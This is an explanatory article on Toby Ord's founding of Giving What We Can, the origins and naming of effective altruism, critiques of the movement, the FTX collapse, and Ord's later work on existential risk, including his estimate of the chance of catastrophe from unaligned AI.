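# Toby Ord, Giving What We Can and the Origins of Effective Altruism

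## Why did Toby Ord found Giving What We Can, and what did its pledge ask?

Toby Ord (born 1979) is an Australian moral philosopher who made his career at the University of Oxford. In 2009 he launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members publicly pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It became one of the sources of effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible and the movement around that project. Ord later turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about it.

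Ord grew up in Melbourne and first studied computer science there. He switched to philosophy because he wanted to make a large positive difference in the world and thought that studying ethics would help. At Oxford he wrote his doctoral thesis under two eminent moral philosophers, John Broome and Derek Parfit. Its subject was consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally. (Utilitarianism, the best-known version, adds that the good is total wellbeing.)

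### The essay question and the drowning child

For his master's degree at Oxford, Ord had to write an essay on whether a person must give up a luxury whenever doing so would save a life. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, he recalled first thinking that the answer was obviously yes. He then saw that if saving a life in a poor country is cheap, the same question applies to every luxury, and someone who keeps answering yes ends up with none.

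The question goes back to a 1972 essay by Peter Singer, another Australian philosopher, called "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer imagines someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will ruin the walker's clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that the walker must do it. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies no matter how far away the child is or how many other people could help. So a person in a rich country who can save a distant child by donating to an aid charity has the same duty as the walker. They have it again after each donation, until giving more would mean giving up something comparable to what it prevents.

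People object to this argument mainly because a donation, unlike pulling a child out of a pond, may achieve nothing, and because the duty has no comfortable stopping point. Ord later worked on both problems. Singer's own conduct encouraged him to take the argument seriously. Singer did not fully meet the standard in his essay, but he gave away a substantial fraction of his income because of it. Ord concluded that philosophers might be discovering real obligations, which ought to change how they live.

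### What a donation buys

Ord already distrusted advertisements promising to save a child for 20 cents. His wife, Bernadette Young, then a medical student, had explained to him that 20 cents might pay for the liquid in a vaccine, but not for the syringe or the health worker who travels to the village. Most of the vaccinated children would never have died of the disease anyway, so preventing one death costs many times as much as one dose.

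Better numbers came from Jason Matheny. As an architecture student, Matheny had found a book called *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* in his university library. He dropped out of his course and went on to help write the second edition, published in 2006 and usually called DCP2. DCP2 estimates the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, or how much good a given sum does. The common unit is a healthy year of life, which counts both longer life and better health (the technical literature has two versions, QALYs and DALYs). This lets economists compare a cure for blindness with a treatment for HIV.

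Ord obtained the data on 108 of these interventions. The median one cost around $300 per healthy year. He estimated that many people in rich countries would pay as much as $30,000 for an extra healthy year of their own, which makes the median intervention about 100 times better value than health care at that price. Some interventions were ten times as cost-effective as the median, and a few were 100 times as cost-effective. The best was about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst.

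Someone who earns $50,000 a year for 40 years and gives away 10% donates $200,000. If each healthy year of life costs $300, that buys about 667 of them, and at $30 each it buys about 6,667. So the choice of charity can matter as much as a tenfold rise in income.

These are 2006 prices. The blogger fyquah writes in *Pledging 2% of my Income to Effective Charities in 2026* that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, now estimates the cost of saving a life at about $3,500 to $5,500. At that cost, $200,000 would save between 36 and 57 lives. Ord claimed in the interview that more than half of the people in the UK could each save 100 lives, but by GiveWell's estimate that would cost $350,000 to $550,000, well above a tenth of a $50,000 salary over a career.

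### The deworming error

In 2011, GiveWell checked one of the DCP2 figures and found a more awkward problem than inflation. DCP2 put the cost of treating children for common intestinal worms at $3.41 per healthy year, making deworming the second-best buy in the book, behind hygiene promotion. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes months of correspondence with six scholars before one of them supplied the underlying spreadsheet, which contained five errors. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, almost 100 times the published figure. The scholars behind the estimate confirmed the major mistakes.

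Nearly all the supposed benefit had come from a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet put the share of Latin American schoolchildren with this symptom at about 22%, when the right figure was about 0.23%. It had counted every child at risk as having the symptom, which overstated the figure 20-fold, and had mixed up two population totals, which inflated it another fivefold. It also overstated the symptom's severity, because a published table had swapped two of its weights and listed a mild impairment as 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where death is 1.

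The errors in the deworming estimate damage Ord's argument more than one bad entry out of 108 might suggest. If the worst interventions cost about $30,000 per healthy year and the best are 10,000 times better, the best must cost about $3, which was the figure given for deworming. The corrected estimate is close to the median. Mistakes are also to be expected at the top of such a list, because errors that make an intervention look better move it up the ranking. GiveWell had been able to examine only the deworming figures closely, but it thought that any independent expert would have caught these errors, and inferred that no such expert had ever checked. Two years later, a contributor to GiveWell's blog (2013) found another, much smaller error in the DCP2 spreadsheet. Giving What We Can had used the deworming estimate in its own work, and its *Neglected tropical diseases* later listed the errors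 among the things the society had learned since writing its first pages on the subject.

Ord accepts that error explains some of the variation and that the extremes may be exaggerated. But he argues that error cannot explain all of it, because eradicating smallpox was more cost-effective than anything in the dataset, which makes numbers that high believable.

The reply's example of smallpox proves that health spending can achieve that much, but it is one famous success, chosen in hindsight, and doesn't show whether any charity now asking for money comes close. Ord's case for the pledge didn't need the full 10,000, though. It used a factor of ten. He said that the average person gives about 1% of income, so someone who gives 10%, to a charity ten times as effective, does 100 times as much good. GiveWell's own best estimate for deworming, after allowing for long-term benefits and other considerations,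 was $30 to $80 per healthy year, which is still roughly four to ten times better than Ord's median.

### Why a pledge, and why 10%

The idea of a lifelong commitment came from Ord's academic work, not from data of this kind, which might have led only to a list of recommended charities. In *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, Ord (2008) examined global consequentialism. An act-consequentialist judges each act by whether an available alternative would have led to a better outcome. A global consequentialist judges everything else this way too, including rules, motives, character traits, ways of making decisions, and whole lives. Ord added that the answer depends on the role a thing is to play, so the best motives to have may differ from the best motives to aspire to.

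The conference paper is abstract and mostly compares four earlier versions of the theory. The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, a case study from about 2013 for a national research assessment, connects the theory to charity. According to the case study, the work convinced Ord that long-term commitments matter more than single acts. One decision to give a fixed share spares the giver from weighing up every purchase, and second-guessing individual purchases achieves little anyway. Focusing on commitments also explains what is wrong with never giving. The lack of any commitment is easy to identify as the fault, while an act-consequentialist struggles to say which coffee or holiday was the wrong one.

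Universities write such case studies to show that their research had effects outside academia, so Oxford had a motive to present the pledge as a direct result of the paper. The dates are consistent with that account. Ord wrote an early version of the paper in 2006, and *Beyond action*, his doctoral thesis (Ord, 2009), applied consequentialism to decision making, motivation and character.

The 10% figure addresses the second complaint against Singer, that his standard is too demanding. A tenth is familiar from religious tithing. It leaves givers a fixed allowance to live on without guilt over each luxury, and Ord expected that people would be more likely to keep to it. To use invented numbers, if 10 people in a thousand would adopt a standard of 50% and 100 would adopt one of 10%, the stricter standard would raise the equivalent of five full incomes and the milder one ten. A consequentialist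 could therefore think that giving half would be better and still have good reason to ask the public for a tenth.

Ord also wanted the pledge to be public, though he knew that many people find it more tasteful to give quietly. In the interview he contrasted his approach with the medieval monk's vow of poverty, which was about the purity of the monk's own soul. Ord was thinking about the people the donations would help, and the giver's modesty matters little to them. He had also moved away from Singer's language of duty, and came to see saving lives as something a person would want to do on learning that it was possible.

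Ord himself gave well beyond what the pledge asked. He decided to live on £20,000 a year and give away whatever he earned above that. A year later he lowered the cap to £18,000, letting it rise with inflation. By December 2019 he had donated £106,000, or 28% of his income. He expects to give about £1 million over his career.

### The launch

Ord's private resolution grew into an organisation because friends and colleagues who heard about his plans wanted to do something similar. In April 2009 he met William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. By Ord's account, the two worked hard for the next seven months to turn ideas Ord had already developed into a real society.

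Accounts disagree about who founded Giving What We Can and when. The organisation names Ord, Young (by then a physician in training) and MacAskill when explaining who started it, but only Ord and MacAskill when explaining how it started. One of its history pages calls the society Ord's "brainchild", and Oxford's case study names him as sole founder. Giving What We Can dates the founding to November 2009, while the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022) gives December. November is almost certainly right, since it fits Ord's seven months and the BBC was covering the story by the middle of that month. The fairest reading is that the idea was Ord's and that MacAskill did much of the work of making it happen. Young's part in the launch itself is the least clear.

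Giving What We Can started with 23 members, including Singer and the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer. Kremer later won a Nobel prize.

*GWWC Pledge History*, by the blogger jefftk (2023), traces the pledge's wording through the Internet Archive, where the earliest copy dates from July 2011. In that version, members recognised that they could do a significant amount of good in the developing world and could live well enough on less. They promised "freely, openly, and without regret" to give at least ten percent of what they earned, from that day until retirement, to whichever organisations could most effectively use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". The pledge was not legally binding, and it named no charity, so members could switch if they found a better one. It was limited to fighting poverty in developing countries until 2014, when the society opened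 it to any way of improving others' lives.

### Promised and given

Within a year the society had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million. The Oxford case study reported 326 members and more than $130 million in pledges. By March 2022 more than 7,000 people had pledged over $2.5 billion. By late August 2026 there were 11,207 lifetime pledgers, plus 1,650 people on a temporary trial pledge, according to Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income*.

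The amount pledged is a forecast of what members will give by the time they retire, and it is much larger than the amount they have given so far. By March 2022, members had donated a little over $250 million of the $2.5 billion they had pledged. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that total recorded giving passed $500 million in 2025. The Oxford case study said that the $130 million pledged was enough to save nearly 57,000 lives. That calculation assumed that members would keep every pledge, and it used a DCP2 cost of about $2,300 per life, well below GiveWell's present range.

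The forecasts now look high as well. The three early totals work out at between $330,000 and $400,000 per member, whereas Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, estimates that the average new pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime. A few rich members can pull up an average, but the bigger reason for the gap is that many people stop giving. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations five years after they began. Members don't have to record their gifts, but surveys found little sign that most of those who didn't were giving. The *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out even faster than that. People don't keep the 10% standard as reliably as the early totals assumed, though Ord may still be right that they keep it more often than they would a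 stricter one, since nobody has compared the two.

Some of the money that members gave would have gone to good charities without any pledge, and the society's researchers try to subtract it. According to Whitfield, they surveyed pledgers to estimate what share of their donations would not have happened without Giving What We Can, and combined the results with those of an earlier evaluation. They assumed that the society had half as much influence on people who did not answer the survey as on those who did. They estimated that the society was responsible for about 37% of the money that ordinary pledgers gave under the pledge and 14% of what the largest donors gave, or 33% overall.

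That share of a lifetime total of $100,000 is about $33,000. The researchers then discount gifts far in the future and exclude gifts to charities whose effectiveness they cannot vouch for, which lowers the figure to about $15,000 per pledge. The evaluation for 2025 produced the same figure after major changes to the model. It concluded that Giving What We Can had caused $16 million in donations to highly effective charities that year at a cost of $2.3 million, or $7 for each dollar spent, down from $30 in 2020–2022. Whitfield (2026), in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, attributed the fall largely to costs that grew faster than the number of pledges.

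Giving What We Can made these estimates of its own impact, and they rest on people's guesses about what they would have done without the pledge. Whitfield acknowledges that there was no strong reason for choosing one half as the figure for people who did not reply. With every assumption set to its most sceptical value, the ratio for 2023–2024 falls from 6 to 0.9, a return slightly below what the society spent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has since compared such estimates from 22 groups that promote effective giving. Among groups with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the differences in the estimates came from the method of calculation, and the rest from real differences between donors.

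## What part did Ord play in starting effective altruism?

Giving What We Can asked its members only for money. In 2011 some of them began to ask what else people could do with their lives, and this led to a wider movement. MacAskill did most of the organising.

In February of that year MacAskill and Ben Todd, who had been at the launch of Giving What We Can, quietly started a project to advise people on careers that do good. They called it High Impact Careers, then briefly 70,000 Hours, and finally 80,000 Hours, roughly the number of hours in a working life. One of its early ideas was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate more. Ord and MacAskill had talked about career choice when they first met, but Ord credits MacAskill and Todd with founding 80,000 Hours.

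### The vote

By August 2011 both groups wanted to hire staff, and MacAskill, then managing director of Giving What We Can, was pushing for a single charity to cover them. MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* that the charity's working title was the High Impact Alliance. The groups also needed a better name for the people they were attracting. They usually used the joke term "super-hardcore do-gooder", and in October MacAskill complained to colleagues that "do-gooder" was a terrible name.

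The directors decided to settle both matters by a vote. MacAskill lists 17 voters, though he isn't certain the list is complete. They included Ord, MacAskill, Todd, and the charity's planned first hires, Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan. On 5 December 2011 they chose from a shortlist of 15 names, among them the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association, the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network. The Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin.

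MacAskill argued for the name "effective altruism". Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism", and people from another group, Leverage Research, preferred "strategic altruism". MacAskill doesn't mention which name Ord preferred.

Ord recalled in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that the voters expected the charity's name to become the movement's name too. But in 2014, MacAskill recalled that the charity was meant to be a legal entity with no public presence, and that he had thought the phrase too abstract to catch on. When he and Ord opened a conference in 2016, Ord said they hadn't been sure anyone would use the name much. The two earlier recollections agree, so the name's success was probably more accidental than Ord later suggested.

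The name "effective altruism" took about a year to catch on. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, who traced the pledge's wording) listed eight possible names for the movement in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he was reporting that people had settled on "effective altruism". MacAskill thinks a talk by Singer, which went online that May, permanently established the term.

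### Roots outside Oxford

The phrase "effective altruism" is older than the vote. In January 2003, someone called Anand wrote an entry titled "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, an online community interested in the technological singularity (a predicted leap to greater-than-human intelligence). Anand argued that $1,000 given to an AIDS foundation might do less lasting good than the same sum spent elsewhere, and gave work on the singularity as the best example of a better use.

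Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used "effective altruist" in a 2007 blog post. He told readers who wanted to be one to think with the part of the brain that handles zeroes on paper, rather than the part that gets upset about an oil-soaked bird. A reader of MacAskill's history later objected that Ord read LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky helped to found, so people in Oxford might not have invented the phrase independently. Yudkowsky declined the credit, saying that he had used the term once and would be surprised if Ord remembered it.

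The ideas also had several sources. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes four communities that converged between 2008 and 2012: the circle around LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, the charity evaluator GiveWell, the online utilitarian forum Felicifia, and the Oxford groups. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in 2007 after they and some colleagues in finance had looked for good data on charities and found little.

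Ord belonged to more than one of these. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* quotes a post he wrote for Felicifia in September 2007, two years before he launched his society. He wrote that as a student he had often argued about ethics late into the night, and friends would ask why he didn't just give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant it as a refutation, but he had come to think it was a sensible suggestion.

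People in these communities often reached the same conclusions separately. In January 2010 Anthis, then in high school, asked on Felicifia which careers would suit a utilitarian. Other users suggested earning money to give away, working on a problem directly, or recruiting more people, a year before 80,000 Hours began. In December 2010 a LessWrong member ran a contest for the best essay explaining the shared ideas. In *When Did EA Start?*, Kaufman (2023) concludes that there was no movement at the beginning of 2008 but there was one by 2012. He doesn't think any single event created it.

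### "Perhaps the prime mover"

Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, introduced Ord in the 2023 interview as "perhaps the prime mover" in the movement's emergence from 2007 to 2013. Wiblin had been on Felicifia himself and knew the history well, but Ord had helped to oversee his employer. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Toby Ord* lists Ord as a trustee of the UK charity, the umbrella body set up to house 80,000 Hours.

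The description fits the early years best. In 2016 MacAskill told the conference audience about his first conversation with Ord, in an Oxford college graveyard. They had planned to talk for an hour but talked for five. Ord already had the idea for Giving What We Can, and MacAskill dropped his other projects to work on it. Ord replied that he didn't think the audience would be there without MacAskill. Each may have been generous to the other on stage, but their accounts are consistent. Ord had been revising his plan since 2006 and still hadn't worked out how to set the organisation up, and it launched within months of MacAskill's arrival. David Edmonds, who wrote a book on the movement's origins, similarly says in The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?* that Ord was the more typical academic, while MacAskill "always had activist instincts".

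From 2011 on, the documents mostly show MacAskill working on 80,000 Hours, the joint charity and the name. Wiblin was speaking of the period when people came to know the movement "by that term", and MacAskill has a much better claim than Ord to credit for the term. GiveWell was recommending charities before Giving What We Can existed.

Anthis prefers not to name any founders because dozens of people were working full time on the movement's research and organisation in its early years. He has called himself a co-founder, so he has a personal interest in how the credit is shared. Official biographies are less careful about naming founders. Giving What We Can describes Ord as a co-founder of "the wider effective altruism movement" but lists only MacAskill as a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, while EA Forum's *Toby Ord* lists Ord as well.

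Ord was the main person behind Giving What We Can and one of several people behind effective altruism. Recruiting MacAskill may have been his second most important contribution to the movement, after the pledge. MacAskill said in 2016 that if they hadn't met, he would probably still be working on the philosophy of language.

### Positive ethics

Ord's influence is easier to see in how effective altruists explained the movement. He had studied utilitarianism for years and thought it got something important right, but he didn't accept the whole theory. Common-sense morality sets two kinds of limits that utilitarianism lacks, constraints and freedoms. Constraints are things a person must not do even to bring about a better outcome, such as killing one patient to transplant the organs into five others. Freedoms are areas of life in which nobody has to choose whatever is best for the world. For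 example, most people think a couple may decide how many children to have without calculating the effect on total happiness.

Utilitarians usually reply that killing the patient would have bad effects in the long run, so their theory forbids it too. Ord wanted a stronger safeguard. He argues that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is reckless to follow one theory when an act is terribly wrong according to all the others. If someone could kill a million people to save a million and one, a simple count of lives would favour doing it. Ord would never be tempted to, because he would also give weight to the other theories.

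Ord took just two ideas from the utilitarians. The first is that helping people is a central part of a moral life. The second is that the amount of help matters, so saving ten lives is ten times as important as saving one. To defend the second, he imagines a donor who can save either one person or ten others, and who has to meet all eleven and hear them plead. He thinks it would be crazy to save the one.

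In 2010 Ord began calling this approach "positive ethics", because most moral thought was about what people shouldn't do and little of it was about the good they could do. He compared it to feminism and environmentalism. Each draws attention to something that others neglect, and people with very different moral views can support it.

That made the movement easy to join. But although Ord dropped the utilitarian claim that there are no moral constraints on doing good, he didn't propose any particular constraints. He has acknowledged that effective altruism offers little guidance on resolving conflicts between doing good and other parts of morality.

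### Crary's objection

Some critics doubt that the two ideas can be separated from the theory they came from. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Alice Crary (2021) says that two Oxford philosophers first formulated the movement as an application of consequentialism. She sets aside whether an effective altruist has to be a consequentialist. In her view, anyone who talks of doing "the most good" has already assumed that we can take a "god's eye" view of the world, from no particular standpoint, and rank what we see.

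Crary, a philosopher at the New School, starts from an objection that economists and political theorists had already made, known as the institutional critique. According to this critique, effective altruists favour simple projects with results that are quick to measure, and so neglect the slower political work of changing the institutions that cause suffering. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities. Of the eight farmed-animal organisations it recommended in 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two concentrated on changing the system. In Leiter Reports' *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), the philosopher Brian Leiter called this the "really decisive" part of her case.

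The best reply, as Edmonds puts it, is that effective altruists aren't committed to charity as such. If lobbying or fighting corruption does more good per pound, they should fund that instead, so the disagreement is about evidence.

Crary anticipates this answer and thinks it misses a deeper problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. Following the Oxford philosophers Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, she holds that people can recognise what matters only from within a situation, with a trained moral sensitivity. Sometimes they see that they should promote someone's welfare, and sometimes that they should give people what they are owed, so there is no neutral scale on which to add up the results. Political movements try to change a society's values, and she thinks anyone who scores them by their measurable effects has misunderstood their purpose.

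This is a serious objection to ranking every cause in a single list, as many effective altruists have tried to do, but a weaker one to Ord's two ideas. Crary allows that it makes sense to speak of better and worse outcomes when we are trying to help people, and Ord's donor facing eleven people is in that position. The donor can save the ten without believing that all of morality works this way. Crary's history is also oversimplified. She writes that the movement stood out from the start for including animals, but Giving What We Can's pledge covered only human poverty until 2014, and her account of two Oxford philosophers leaves out GiveWell and LessWrong.

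### FTX

The movement faced a much harder test in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to make a fortune and give it away after MacAskill encouraged him to go into business rather than work for a charity. Ord estimated that Bankman-Fried's money had roughly doubled the funds committed to the movement's causes. When Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, got into trouble, it used FTX customers' money. A court later convicted him of stealing $8 billion from them.

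In February 2023 Ord opened the movement's main conference with a talk he published as *Reflecting on the Last Year* (2023). He suggested that Bankman-Fried was a "naive utilitarian", someone who tries to decide everything by calculating which act will have the best results. He argued that deciding this way is a mistake even for people who care only about results.

Ord began with a choice between saving one life, 99 lives or 100 lives. A strict maximiser considers 100 the right answer and the other two wrong. Ord thinks it matters most to avoid saving only one. The last step to the maximum can also be dangerous, because people make the easy improvements first. A keen runner gets fitter and happier at first, but one who cares only about a faster time will eventually sacrifice friends and career for it.

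Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plan scores 99 for happiness and 50 for freedom, and another scores 100 and 0. Someone who cares only about happiness would pick the second. But if freedom gets a tenth of the weight, the first plan scores 94.1 overall and the second scores 90. So maximizing happiness can be a bad choice if we are slightly wrong about what matters, and stopping just short of the maximum gives up very little.

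Even someone who is certain that only happiness matters has to work with people who disagree. In the interview Ord connected this to what he calls moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that each thinks improves the world. For example, two friends who plan to give $1,000 each to opposing political campaigns could instead send the $2,000 to a charity they both like. Such deals require a lot of trust, since either friend might have been planning to support that charity anyway, so someone who pursues a single goal by any means will find few partners.

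Ord's other argument came from the global consequentialism of his doctoral thesis. Constant calculation is a poor way to make decisions when judged by its results, because people miscalculate and tend to favour themselves, so a good consequentialist would normally follow common-sense morality. By the same test, honesty and integrity count as virtues because people who have them tend to do more good.

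Ord offered a simple model of how much character matters. The best charities may be hundreds of times better than typical ones, and nobody is hundreds of times more virtuous than average, but character multiplies the effect of everything else a person does, and the multiplier can be negative. In the talk, Ord put it between about −5 and +5, with 1 as typical; in the interview a few months later, he thought most people fell between −1 and +1. If a project would do 10 units of good when run by a typical person, someone with a multiplier of −0.5 would turn it into 5 units of harm, and would turn a 1,000-unit project into 500 units of harm. So the more ambitious the plan, the more carefully others should look at whoever is running it, especially if the plan begins with gaining money or power.

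The numbers are guesses, as the change between the two versions shows, and the model gives no way to measure anyone's character in advance. The argument about maximising also fits FTX less well than it first appears, because theft from customers isn't a subtle cost that shows up only in the last 1% of optimisation. Ord thought Bankman-Fried's bets were bad even by utilitarian standards, since the movement already had plenty of money and each extra dollar would have done less good than the one before. He conceded that pride, shame or plain error might explain the fraud better than any philosophy. Some effective altruists who heard or read the talk were disappointed because they had wanted to hear about governance. They pointed out that encouraging good character isn't enough to prevent financial crime. Ord had partly anticipated this objection by saying in the talk that character wasn't the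 most important thing to improve.

Ord conceded that the movement bore some responsibility. Bankman-Fried had been a committed utilitarian before he heard of effective altruism, and Ord had warned in *The Precipice* that "a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause". But he didn't think that this let the movement "off the hook". Effective altruists had given Bankman-Fried a sympathetic audience, one that would agree, in line with Ord's own principle of scale, that ten times as much money might do ten times as much good. They had also vouched for him, and he had exploited the reputation this gave him. Ord himself had felt uneasy about Bankman-Fried. He had thought he would cut corners, though not that he would rob people of their savings, and said afterwards that even a willingness to cut corners might have been reason enough to be much more cautious.

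## How did Ord's own work move from poverty to existential risk and AI?

Ord had ties to the study of humanity's long-run prospects before he launched Giving What We Can in 2009, although his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, did not appear until 2020. In 2006 he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the year before to study those prospects. He and Bostrom published a paper that year, but it was about human enhancement rather than existential risk. It asked whether people who object to making humans more intelligent are simply attached to the way things are.

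By 2008 Ord was writing about risks that are very unlikely but would be disastrous. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and physicists had argued that the chance was minute. "Probing the Improbable", which Ord wrote with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, pointed out that such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. GiveWell ran into the same problem three years later when it examined the deworming spreadsheet.

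In 2014 Ord and Nick Beckstead, another Oxford philosopher, wrote about existential risk from new technologies for a report by the UK government's chief scientific adviser. This was years before Ord made existential risk his main work.

Ord explains the delay in *The Precipice* (2020). He says he came to existential risk "only reluctantly", because there was so much suffering in the present and the future seemed abstract by comparison. He changed his focus once he came to think that the risks were as real and urgent as poverty, and even more neglected. This account fits the dates, but he doesn't name an argument or event that prompted the change. He also nearly didn't write the book. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he recalls worrying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in every area, might arrive too soon for a book to matter.

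### From distant people to future people

Ord's argument for protecting the future starts from Singer's premise that a child's life is no less important because she is far away. Ord thinks the same is true of distance in time. He then applies the rule he had used to choose charities, that effort should go where it does the most good. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, while the Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years or more. If humanity lasts even a small part of that time, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and they can't protect themselves from us.

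Ord already had a reason to think about time, because health economists often count future benefits for less than present ones. He and Rob Wiblin wrote a paper on whether they should. At a common discount rate of 3% a year, a healthy year of life a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of one today. Over 500 years, the same rate makes one life now worth more than two million lives then. Ord rejects discounting people's wellbeing merely because it comes later.

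One weakness in the comparison with Singer's pond is that the drowning child already exists, whereas preventing extinction mostly allows people to come into existence who otherwise never would. Someone may think that we must help people without thinking that we must create them. In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Ord tried to show how odd it would be to be indifferent to extinction. He imagined Angela Merkel calling a 50% chance of humanity's destruction irrelevant because nobody would be left for it to be bad for. But extinction would also kill everyone alive, which is reason enough for Merkel to worry. Derek Parfit, Ord's thesis supervisor, offered a better test. He compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody, and held that the second would be many times worse. Anyone who thinks it would be only slightly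 worse won't accept that future lives matter as much as Ord says.

Ord also gives reasons to reduce existential risk that don't depend on counting future lives. One is a duty to the past. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, described society as a partnership across generations, and Ord argues that a generation that destroyed what it inherited would be the worst that ever lived. Another is virtue, which he applies to humanity as a whole. He says that risking a billion years of civilisation to improve one century is like risking your whole life for one minute, though for an 80-year life it's closer to four minutes. Finally, humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe, which would make their loss matter on a cosmic scale.

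People who reject utilitarianism can accept the conclusion on these grounds, just as they could accept the case for giving through Ord's "positive ethics". But these grounds don't settle how much of our effort should go to the future. We can have both a duty not to squander an inheritance and a duty to the poor, and Burke gives no way to tell which is greater.

Ord and MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The name was in public use by September 2017, when Wiblin discussed common objections to the view with Ord. The idea is older than the name, since Bostrom had argued for it in the early 2000s and Beckstead had written at length on "the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future". Ord deserves more credit for the name, and for explaining the idea to a wide audience, than for the idea itself.

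### One in six

In *The Precipice* Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. His estimates for particular risks vary enormously:

| Risk over the next century | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |

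The last of these is supported by evidence from our species' survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk must be far lower. Ord worked out the details with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall in a 2019 paper.

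No such record exists for dangers that people have only recently created. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, asked Ord why he rated engineered pandemics so much higher than natural ones. He answered that a natural virus evolves to spread and kills its host only as far as that helps it spread, whereas a weapon-maker or a murderous cult might design one to kill everybody. That is a good reason to think the risk is higher, but it isn't enough to establish that the risk is one in 30 rather than one in 300.

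Ord reached the 10% figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, which was roughly what AI experts believed at the time. If that happened, he thought there was a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. He worried because something like intelligence is why humans, and not orangutans, decide what happens on Earth, and we would be giving up that advantage.

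The second guess has much less support than the first, and the answer depends on it just as heavily. Replacing 20% with 2% gives a risk of one in 100 and lowers Ord's total for all risks from one in six to about one in 13. Ord makes a fair reply in the book that it wouldn't take much evidence to move a person from one in 100 to one in ten, and that either figure would make AI a global priority. So the numbers are best read as showing how worried Ord is and which risks worry him most.

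Other people who study these risks have been about as worried. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) mentions a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes where participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. But people who attend such a conference are not a random sample.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad asks what follows from the estimates, without disputing them. His answer is surprising, because a bigger risk seems obviously more worth reducing. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord.

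Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Multiplying each chance by *v* and adding the results gives the expected value of the future, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of five centuries if *r* is one in six, and of 999 centuries if *r* is one in 1,000.

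Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus the expected value of the future after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*, or six centuries' worth in Ord's case. Multiplying these cancels *r* and leaves a gain of *fv*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, and eliminating it is worth only one century, whether the risk was high or low. A higher risk gives us more to prevent, but it also shortens the future we can expect to save.

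That is far less than the astronomical benefits longtermists often claim, but it could still be a bargain. If eight billion people are alive throughout, a century contains 800 billion years of life. If a billion dollars cut this century's risk by a thousandth of its size, the gain would be worth 800 million of those years, at $1.25 each. The median health programme in Ord's data cost hundreds of dollars per healthy year. If the same money cut the risk by only a millionth of its size, each year would cost $1,250, and the health programme would be cheaper. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so on this model the choice between poverty and existential risk is an ordinary question of cost-effectiveness.

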